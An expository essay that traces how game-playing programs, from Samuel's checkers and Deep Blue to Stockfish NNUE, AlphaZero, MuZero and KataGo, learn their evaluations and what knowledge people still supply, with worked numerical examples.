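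Here $Z_i$ is the example at step $i$, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that example, and $P_M$ is the finished network. If the losses on five examples are 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished network's loss is 2 bits on each, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be a bound. A stricter method, which trains a second network on the outputs of the first, takes two to ten times as long. It usually gives values several times smaller, but the two methods largely agree on which datasets contain more structure.

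In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule. They trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps later, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of such data. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted the result almost perfectly, so the data had little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable structure. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the networks got more computing, which indicates high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced data from which a network could learn much.

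A second experiment with rule 54 resembles the question about chess. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out 16 rows on the way, each four steps after the last. With little computing, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. Their epiplexity rose as computing increased, probably because they were learning to recognise patterns that travel along the row and collide. Past a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it, and an observer with enough computing to run the rule does not need to know about the patterns.

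AlphaZero's weights can be understood in the same way. They contain a lot of structure for anyone who can't search chess to the end, and would be superfluous for someone who could. Finzi and colleagues argue this by analogy, without measuring AlphaZero, but their argument explains better than Dietterich's test why training matters. It also makes clear that computation can create knowledge, in the sense that matters to a machine or person with limited time, even without new facts.

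Epiplexity does not measure how useful the structure is. The same team trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first makes the task harder, because the network has to work out how the game reached that position. This version had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, a network with 10 million weights that had learned from it was clearly better than one that had learned from the other version at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but only about as good at chess puzzles. Epiplexity also does not depend on who wrote the program, because $P^*$ would be the same length if a person had typed it in by hand.

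### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

François Chollet, then at Google, brought the supplier back into the account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by providing almost unlimited training. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a given level of skill, and leaving out the weighting and averaging over tasks, his formula has the form

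$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

where the numerator reflects how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. A program that needs millions of games to become strong would score lower than one that got there in a thousand, if both started with the same knowledge. By Mitchell's definition both have learned, and a match between them would show no difference.

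The formula is hard to use because Chollet expresses its terms through the lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can compute. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a formal system cannot prove any particular string to be more complex than some constant. That constant is often no more than a few thousand, and modern networks are vastly larger. Their objection to measures that ignore computing time also applies here. The shortest program that plays perfect chess consists of the rules and an exhaustive search. By this measure, a system that starts with the rules already has nearly everything it needs, and one that starts with a fully trained network has hardly any more.

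Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He designed the puzzles to need only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, so that solvers would start with roughly the same knowledge. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Melanie Mitchell objected in 2023 that many of the puzzles are hard even for people, and that the collection does not test particular concepts systematically. A solver might get one puzzle about "inside" and "outside" right without grasping the concept. Their set, ConceptARC, therefore has several puzzles for each concept, so a shortcut that happens to fit one puzzle is less likely to work on the others.

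## Scoring a position: weights set by hand and weights learned

Learned knowledge has replaced hand-supplied knowledge more completely in the evaluation function than in any other part of a game program. The change took more than sixty years and was uneven. Samuel's checkers program was adjusting its own weights in 1959, while the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 still used mostly weights set by hand. Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so training the weights requires a substitute target.

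### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel built on Shannon's design, with its weighted sum and minimax search. His program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move, and further when a capture was pending. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) compared two ways of improving this program through play.

In rote learning, the program stored the positions it met in its games, each with the score its look-ahead had produced. When a stored position came up later at the end of a three-move look-ahead, the program used the stored score. That score already rested on three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. By Dietterich's test this is symbol-level learning, because storing a score only saves the time needed to recalculate it. Samuel also had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. With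 two kings against one, practically every position scores as a win, so the program may wander without finishing the game. He had the program reduce a score slightly each time it carried the score back a move, so that closer wins scored higher than distant ones.

The memory tape eventually held about 53,000 positions. Samuel had fixed the scoring formula beforehand. It had four terms, and he picked their weights by testing several sets against published games. The program learned to open very well and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game barely improved. He rated the program a better-than-average novice and estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many stored positions.

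Samuel's second method, which he called generalization, changed the weights themselves. He listed 38 terms that he thought might matter, such as mobility. The scoring formula used 16 of them at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. The program played both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from weights that had stopped improving.

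The target came from the program's own look-ahead. Alpha scored a position, and at its next move it compared that score with the one that looking ahead from the new position gave. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score was too low, so the terms that had raised it deserved more weight. For each term the program kept a running measure $C$ of how often the sign of the term's contribution matched the sign of delta:

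$$C_N = C_{N-1} + \frac{s - C_{N-1}}{N}$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the signs match and −1 if they don't, and $N$ is roughly the number of times the program has used the term. If $C$ is 0.5 and $N$ is 16, a match raises $C$ to 0.53 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.41. The program gave the term with the largest $C$ the maximum weight and scaled the others down by powers of two. For example, if two terms had $C$ values of 0.7 and 0.2, the program rounded their ratio of 3.5 down to 3 and made the first term's weight 2³ = 8 times the second's. It reversed the sign of any term with a negative $C$. In the toy chess program, the size of each correction depended on the size of the error, while Samuel's procedure used mainly the sign, though it gave extra weight to cases where the number of pieces changed or the game was nearly decided.

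Samuel also set one term himself, the advantage in pieces, and did not let the program change it. If he had reversed its sign, he noted, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. Without this term, a procedure that only makes successive scores agree could succeed by measuring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel held in his dispute with Wiener that a machine's intentions are its programmer's, and in the checkers program he supplied them through this fixed term.

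Samuel reported that the program needed only 8 to 10 hours of machine play to outplay him. But its learning was erratic. During the first 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with the opposite sign. Samuel found several causes. Bad moves by the opponent raised Alpha's scores and misled the adjustment. The program introduced new terms too often and let them dominate on little evidence. It also credited the position just before a spectacular move, although earlier moves had set up that move. After Samuel changed the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first 28. A programming error makes the two series hard to compare, because Beta could not adopt Alpha's weights for part of the second one.

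The two methods had different strengths. The generalizing program soon played the middle game well but opened weakly. After 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel put the lack of any method for generating new terms first in his list of defects and reported no progress on it. Learning soon reached a plateau because the list of terms was inadequate. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". He improved on the weighted sum, in which the value of one term cannot depend on another, by using "signature tables" that held a learned value for each combination of a few terms. The program still lost all four of its games by mail against the world champion,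 W. F. Hellman, in 1965, and drew one hurried game played face to face.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up their values. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), people created or tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. An earlier version with about 6,400 features had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the team spent most of the time between the matches working on the evaluation function. Some of the new features addressed particular faults seen in the 1996 games or in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

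One group of patterns concerns rooks on files, the columns of the board. A rook is usually stronger on a file without pawns, where it can move into the enemy position. Deep Blue's chips scanned the board one file at a time, recorded five facts about each file, and used them to look up an entry in a table. Suppose White has one rook on the f-file, there are no pawns on the file, and the rook can safely reach Black's end of the board:

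| What the chip checks | Possible codes | Code here |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy pawn on the file | 0 = yes, 1 = no | 1 |
| Obstacles to the rook | 0 (none) to 3 | 0 |
| Own pawn on the file | 0 = yes, 1 = no | 1 |
| Own rooks not behind own pawns | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Closeness to the centre | 0 (edge) to 3 (middle) | 2 |

The codes allow 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and each side has its own table with one entry per combination. An entry contains a base value from 0 to 63 and two codes that determine how much the rook increases the danger to the enemy king. Suppose the base value here is 20 and the multiplier for kings castled on opposite sides is 1.5. The chip adds 20 to White's score. If White has castled queenside and Black's king is on g8, next to the f-file, the chip also adds 20 × 1.5 = 30 to the king-safety calculation. Deep Blue then scales the king-safety score by the material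 on the board, so it has almost no effect in an endgame.

Another rule covered pawns that might leave their file by capturing an enemy pawn. A rook behind such a pawn received about half the value given for an unblocked file. Campbell and colleagues describe this feature as critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

A chess player can follow this calculation and dispute any number in it. But there were so many features that their weights became difficult to set, and a separate program had to set groups of related weights together. The team could change the weights at any time, but the features were built into the chips. Adding a feature meant either making new chips or adjusting the score in software, and the software adjustment slowed the search.

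Automated tools did part of the work. One searched for "noisy" features in the 1996 version by repeatedly adjusting the weights of selected features in whatever direction improved the result, then flagging those whose weights never settled. The team suspected that the definitions of these features left out relevant circumstances, so they examined them by hand and substantially changed several, including the one for rooks on files.

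Another tool used comparison training, a method developed by the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro, which adjusts the weights so that the position after an expert's move scores higher than the positions after the moves the expert rejected. The team applied it to pawn shelter, the protection that pawns give their own king, and found that the hand-set weights were systematically too low. They raised these weights before the 1997 match, and there is some evidence that this improved Deep Blue's play. The features themselves stayed the same, because the experts had chosen relevant features but given them too little weight.

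Some of the same people had already tried learning from grandmasters' moves in 1988, for Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought. Andreas Nowatzyk's notes, which Ablett reposted in *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, describe how he fitted roughly 100 parameters to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. The fitting made the program agree with grandmasters more often, but more agreement did not always mean better play. The scores of good and bad moves drew closer together, and play became more erratic. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting, although agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30. Nowatzyk thought that 868 games were too few for so many parameters. He also noted that the tuning looked only three moves ahead, while Deep Thought looked at least nine ahead in play. The fitted tables contained some chess principles that nobody had put there, such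 as a larger bonus for advancing pawns near the centre.

Deep Blue also used grandmaster games to help choose opening moves. Its hand-made opening book held only about 4,000 positions. For other openings, the team built an "extended book", which summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. A move earned a bonus if many players had chosen it, if strong players had chosen it recently, or if it had led to good results. If a move had a 10-point bonus, the program chose it unless its search found another more than 10 points better. The largest bonuses were worth half a pawn. The bonuses came from data, but a person wrote the formula that combined these factors, and Campbell and colleagues called it ad hoc.

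### Logistello

In August 1997, three months after Kasparov's defeat, the Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Logistello's developer reports in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) that all the components that decided its moves were tuned automatically. Logistello examined about 160,000 positions a second on an ordinary PC, compared with Deep Blue's average of 126 million on its longer searches. The games differ too much for the two victories to show whether learned weights are better than hand-set ones.

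Logistello scored a position by looking at small groups of squares, such as rows, diagonals and corners. Each square is empty, black or white, so a 3 × 3 corner has 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible arrangements. The program looked up the weight for each group's current arrangement and added the weights. It had separate weights for 13 stages of the game, about 1.2 million in all, even though mirrored arrangements shared a weight as they did in MENACE. Like Samuel's signature tables, this scheme let the value of one disc depend on the discs around it.

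Buro generated several million training positions by having the program play itself. He labelled each with its true minimax value or an approximation, and a computer chose the weights that minimized the sum of the squared errors. This target has an advantage over Deep Thought's because it measures how good a position is instead of which move an expert preferred. Fitting all the weights together brought a gain equal to looking two moves further ahead or running on a computer ten times as fast. The version used for comparison had already estimated its weights by a simpler statistical method, so the gain came from better learning and not from giving up hand-set weights.

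A person still chose the groups of squares, after many experiments on accuracy and speed. Buro thought this was the right division of labour, because people are good at finding the building blocks and a computer can work out the details. Each weight in Logistello is easy to interpret, since it belongs to one arrangement of discs at one stage of the game. But nobody could review 1.2 million of them, or explain in terms of Othello strategy why one arrangement scored slightly more than another.

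### Stockfish's two evaluations

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that volunteers develop and test. Until 2020 it used an evaluation function that experts had written in terms of chess concepts. The developers tested and tuned its weights on Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games between versions, so the weights reflected game results as well as expert opinion. On 6 August 2020, the Stockfish team announced that the program could now use a trained network instead. The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The idea came from shogi, or Japanese chess.

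*The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (Goucher, 2021) explains how the early version worked. Its inputs describe the board twice, once from each king's point of view. An input is switched on when, for example, "my king is on g1 and my rook is on d1". For each of the king's 64 possible squares, there is one input for each of 10 kinds of other piece on each of 64 squares, plus one unused input left over from shogi, which makes 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs per king. The network turns each view into 256 numbers and passes both sets through three much smaller layers to produce a single score. About 10.5 million of its weights are in the first layer and only about 17,500 are in the rest.

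A first layer of this size would normally be too slow for a program that scores tens of millions of positions a second, but few of its inputs are on at once. Each view has at most 30 on, one for each piece other than the kings. Each input has its own column of 256 weights, and the program gets its 256 numbers by adding the columns for the inputs that are on to a fixed starting value. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the column for a knight on g1 and adds the one for a knight on f3. If the move is a capture, it also subtracts the captured piece's column. The program has to rebuild a view only when that view's king moves. With these shortcuts, Stockfish still examined about 50 million positions a second, half as many as before.

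The first training scores came from the old version of Stockfish, which searched ahead from millions of positions using its hand-written evaluation. The network learned to predict these scores without searching, so its weights reflected both the experts' knowledge and the results of calculation. The developers could then put the network into Stockfish, produce better scores by searching with it, and train another network on those. One commenter on Goucher's article said that the networks Stockfish adopted came from repeating this process.

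In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish's latest network had been trained on data from Leela's games against itself. A contributor to the forum discussion *NNUE training set generation* described the training data of that period as a mixture of Leela's data and Stockfish's own games. Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data. The current version, Stockfish 19, was released on 5 September 2026 (VandeVondele, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*). A strong Leela network rescored all of the hundreds of billions of positions in Stockfish 19's training set. Stockfish therefore now learns from scores produced by a learned network instead of the experts' old formula.

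In 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with the network was about 93 Elo stronger than Stockfish without it. Both versions used the same kind of search, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of scoring. It does not show how much of the gain came from learning the weights instead of setting them by hand, because the network also has different inputs and far more weights than the formula it replaced. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11.

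The gap later widened. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* describes the hand-written evaluation as about 250 Elo weaker. By the Elo formula, the version with the network would average about 0.81 points per game against the other. Some of this difference comes from the code around the network. A test in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025) showed a gap of nearly 300 Elo, but Jörg Oster objected there that the developers had by then tuned the search for the network, and that those changes might not suit the hand-written evaluation. The developers had also stopped improving the hand-written evaluation while they kept training new networks.

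For a while Stockfish used both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a change in August 2020 reserved the network for positions where material was fairly even and used the faster hand-written code elsewhere, which gained about 20 Elo. The old code also helped with positions the network misjudged. Most serious players know that a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board often can't win if the bishop doesn't move on the colour of the pawn's promotion square, because the defending king can sit safely in the corner. Next Chess Move's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns* records that the network could not recognise such draws. Stockfish might therefore trade pieces to reach one when it should have been winning. The developers corrected this without retraining the network, by switching to the hand-written evaluation whenever one side had only bishops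 and pawns and the other only pawns. A learned evaluation has no line of code for a particular kind of ending, so correcting the network itself means changing its data, inputs or training, then checking that it has not become worse elsewhere.

By 2023 the old evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code but added very little to its strength. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that deleting it lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo in tests of 100,000 games each. The developers had hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they had not. They removed it in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. That release added a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly, which had been the old code's remaining advantage. Stockfish 19 dropped the small network because it sometimes scored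 positions badly.

Some users regretted losing an evaluation they could read. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one participant said that the classical evaluation's terms matched ideas from chess theory and that grandmasters he knew found it useful to compare its judgements with the network's. Another was surprised that anyone had considered the hand-written scores human-like. Readers could see in the old code which concepts went into a score, though a grandmaster might not have combined them in the same way.

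The network does not contain a number for the value of a rook. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, added a command that estimates this value by removing the rook from the board, scoring the position again and putting the rook back. If the score falls from 1.2 to −3.6, that rook is worth 4.8 in this position. The result is easy to read, but it does not show why the rook is worth that much, and the value may be quite different after the next move.

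People have also gone back to choosing features. In November 2025, developers added "threat inputs" to the network, which switch on when one piece attacks or defends another. The change took more than half a year, according to sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, and gained about 14 Elo in one test. Stockfish 19 removed some threat inputs as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. A chess player would recognise threats and pawn pairs as worth looking at, much like the terms on Samuel's list. But the value of a threat is set by training, and a network can combine it with everything else on the board.

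### The search around the evaluation

People wrote the search in all four programs. Samuel, Deep Blue's team, Buro and the Stockfish developers all used minimax, eventually with alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that skips moves that cannot affect the choice. In the toy chess program with typed-in weights, move A is worth at least 0.6. The first reply to move B leads to a score of 0.3, so B is worse than A and the program can skip the second reply. Samuel calculated in 1967 that looking ten moves ahead, with eight moves available in every position, would take more than 1,000 hours without the shortcut and about five minutes with it if the program examined the moves in the best order.

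The evaluation still influences which lines the search examines. With the toy program's fitted weights, move A is worth −1 and the first reply to B scores 1.5, so the program must also examine the second reply. The new weights have changed the path of the search without any change to its instructions.

Data can also supply numbers inside a hand-written search. Logistello skipped lines of play that were probably irrelevant, and Buro used statistical fitting to estimate how reliably a shallow search predicts the result of a deeper one. Stockfish 18 uses a hand-written rule, called "correction history", to adjust the network's scores during a game based on patterns in the positions it has just searched.

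## What a self-taught game player is still given

Stockfish's learned evaluation is used by a search that people spent years refining for chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero did without nearly all of that work. It began with random weights, saw no human games, and in 2017 overtook the Stockfish of the day after about four hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) called this learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate, with "no domain knowledge except the game rules", although people had still supplied a good deal.

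### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a number $v$ that estimates the result of the game, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The network's weights start out random, so neither output is meaningful before training.

The hand-written search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the game tree one position at a time instead of examining every reply to a fixed depth. (The name comes from older versions that finished games with random moves to see who won. AlphaZero uses $v$ instead.) Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates this position once, and the search adds the value to the running average of every move on the path.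 At each step down the tree, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, from the point of view of the player to move. $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken it, and the sum covers all moves in the position. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability and few simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives $c$ as 1.25 plus a term that grows with the number of simulations and reaches only about 0.04 after 800.

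Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 16 simulations from it:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.6 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Rook | 0.3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Pawn | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The next simulation takes the rook move. If it returns a value of 0.30, the rook move's average drops to 0.54 and its total to 0.80. The knight move's total is now higher, at 0.81, so the simulation after that takes the knight move.

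In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move and converts the visit counts into probabilities $\pi$. If the knight, rook and pawn moves get 240, 520 and 40 visits, $\pi$ is 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, whereas in a match it plays the most visited move. In training it also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that it occasionally explores moves the network rates poorly.

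When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$. For every position in the game, training then reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$, $\theta$ stands for all its weights, and $k$ is a small constant that discourages large weights. If the network estimated $v$ = 0.5 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.25. In the example above, the second term is 1.05, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.79 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The computer shifts the weights to reduce the loss, as in the toy chess program, and the next games use the new weights.

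The search usually finds better moves than the network's first choice because it looks ahead. The network learns to prefer those moves before any search, which gives the next search a better starting point. The result of the game keeps the program from merely agreeing with its own estimates. The fixed term for pieces did the same in Samuel's program. Near the end of a game, the search's simulations also reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly, and accurate values can spread from there to earlier positions.

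The designers also chose a search that suits a learned evaluation. Minimax carries a single score up from the bottom of the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging scores over many positions, as their search does, lets the network's errors partly cancel out. But minimax can also work well with a network, as it did in Stockfish three years later.

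### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero came third in a series of four DeepMind programs, each of which needed less from people than the one before. People designed the network and wrote the tree search for all four. The other main ingredients changed:

| | AlphaGo (2015–16) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human games** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Input** | Stones and hand-made features | Stones, now and in recent positions | Pieces, recent positions, counters for special rules | Board positions or video-game screens |
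| **Rules inside the search** | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Learned, apart from the legal moves in the current position |
| **Goal** | Win | Win | Best expected result | Best expected result or score |

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It used two networks. One learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play, and the other learned to predict the winner of a game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero replaced both with one network trained only on self-play.

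The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had a similar design but used human games and hand-made features.

The team also trained a network of the same design on expert games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero played better after a day of training. Nowatzyk had seen the same thing with Deep Thought. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board with repeated threats to capture it, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

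AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Its training and match results in 2017 were:

| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times were short because DeepMind used a lot of hardware. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the training games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish 8 still used a hand-written evaluation, so the result doesn't apply to later versions.

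Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge they had given AlphaZero. The search used the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The team also arranged the network's inputs and outputs to match the board. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Twelve grids show where each kind of piece stands and two record repeated positions. This set of 14 is included for the current position and each of the seven before it. The last seven grids cover matters such as castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The output has 4,672 entries, one for each combination of a starting square and a way of moving from it. With a plainer list of moves, AlphaZero reached almost the same final strength but trained slightly more slowly. The team used typical game lengths to limit the number of moves, and the typical number of legal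 moves to set the amount of noise.

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero were given the knowledge that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which they used to turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use them for any game. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go, but it had trained on more than four times as many games, which may have made up for the missing knowledge.

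MuZero learned its own substitute for the rules. One part of its network converts the recent positions into a list of numbers. A second takes this list and a possible move, and produces a new list and a prediction of any points scored immediately. A third produces move probabilities and a value from either list. The search can therefore look ahead without constructing a board. In training, MuZero follows the moves of a recorded game for five steps and adjusts all three parts so that their predictions match the search's choices and the results. Training does not require the lists to describe a board position.

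The program still gets the legal moves for the current position. Deeper in the search tree, it may consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities because they never occur in its games. The search can continue past checkmate, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and did slightly better at Go while using less computation for each evaluation in its search. It also set new records for average and median scores across 57 Atari video games. Its search had no built-in rules, but its training games took place in software that enforced the rules and reported the winner. The designers also used their knowledge of chess when they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight, so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can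 be drawn after fifty moves by each side without progress, and eight positions are too few to show whether that has happened.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to the term "tabula rasa" before MuZero existed. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) divided what a system needs into algorithms, ways of representing a problem, knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's Go programs began with the rules, the shape of the board and a tree search. They also had convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every part of the board, so what the network learns about a pattern in one corner carries over to the others.

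Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program came closer to a blank slate, since it was given no rules, tree search or game-specific representation. He inferred that this program could not have played Go at the top level and that AlphaGo owed part of its strength to its extra structure. Schrittwieser and colleagues support this inference, writing in 2019 that methods without a model of the game were still far behind in chess and Go.

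AlphaGo Zero's results also support Marcus. Without search, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. Two design choices that the training data did not determine also made a large difference. When the team trained several networks on the same self-play games, a newer arrangement of layers raised the rating by more than 600 Elo, and combining move prediction and position scoring in one network raised it by about another 600.

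Most of this structure is arguably general. Convolution had already proved useful for recognising photographs, and the tree search contains no advice about which moves are good. Plaat concludes that chess, shogi and Go do not need different kinds of program, although their patterns of play differ greatly. Size is a limited guide to the importance of the supplied part, which is tiny beside the tens of millions of learned weights. The search code is short, yet removing it lowers AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 Elo.

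Marcus had expected that one system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems. MuZero countered that part of his objection by playing both with AlphaZero's kind of search and learning most of what AlphaZero took from the rules. It does not refute the main part of his argument, because its search and convolutional layers were still built in. The search mattered much less in Atari than in board games. Atari play was already good with one simulation per move and stopped improving after about 100.

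Marcus considered it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than the company suggested. He was less sure how much built-in knowledge helps in general, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds help across many tasks.

### KataGo and the price of doing without help

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that built on AlphaZero's method and started from random play, but restored some of the help that DeepMind had removed. The network's inputs marked stones that a ladder could capture, groups with few adjacent empty points, and areas that were safe even if their owner stopped defending them. Two small rules also shortened the ends of games.

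Wu then repeated the first two days of training without these Go-specific inputs and rules. The reduced version reached 1,168 Elo and the full one 1,329. By the Elo formula, the full version would average about 0.72 points per game against the other. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. (Wu removed the inputs and the rules together, so the experiment does not show what each contributed.)

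Another change relied on knowing how Go is scored. AlphaZero's network gets only one result per game, and that result does not show what part of the board it misjudged. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board, so an error in one corner produces a correction for that corner. Training without these extra predictions took about 1.65 times as long.

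General improvements helped too. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, which produced more finished games to learn from. Another let every part of the network use information from the whole board. If the separate effects multiply, as Wu assumed, the four general techniques he tested together made training about 3.6 times faster, and the two kinds of Go knowledge together made it about 2.6 times faster.

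KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu estimated that its training took about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF. The tests of individual changes were too short to show whether hand-made inputs make a program stronger in the end or only speed up its training. Wu concluded that AlphaZero's success without such features was "far from obsoleting them". According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's training later grew to more than 15,000 processor-days, and it kept the hand-made inputs.

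KataGo also overcame one of the limits Marcus had pointed out, that a trained network was tied to one board size. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 and under several versions of the rules. The network's flexibility came partly from this varied training and partly from layers he designed to work at any board size.

### Why a blank slate cannot generalise

A learner with no built-in preferences could not use its experience to judge anything new. Suppose it has to predict who wins from two facts about a position: whether White has more material and whether White's king is safe. It has seen White win with both advantages and lose with neither. Four rules fit these results equally well:

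| White's position | Result seen | More material wins | Safe king wins | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More material, safe king | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| Neither | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| More material only | – | Win | Loss | Loss | Win |
| Safe king only | – | Loss | Win | Loss | Win |

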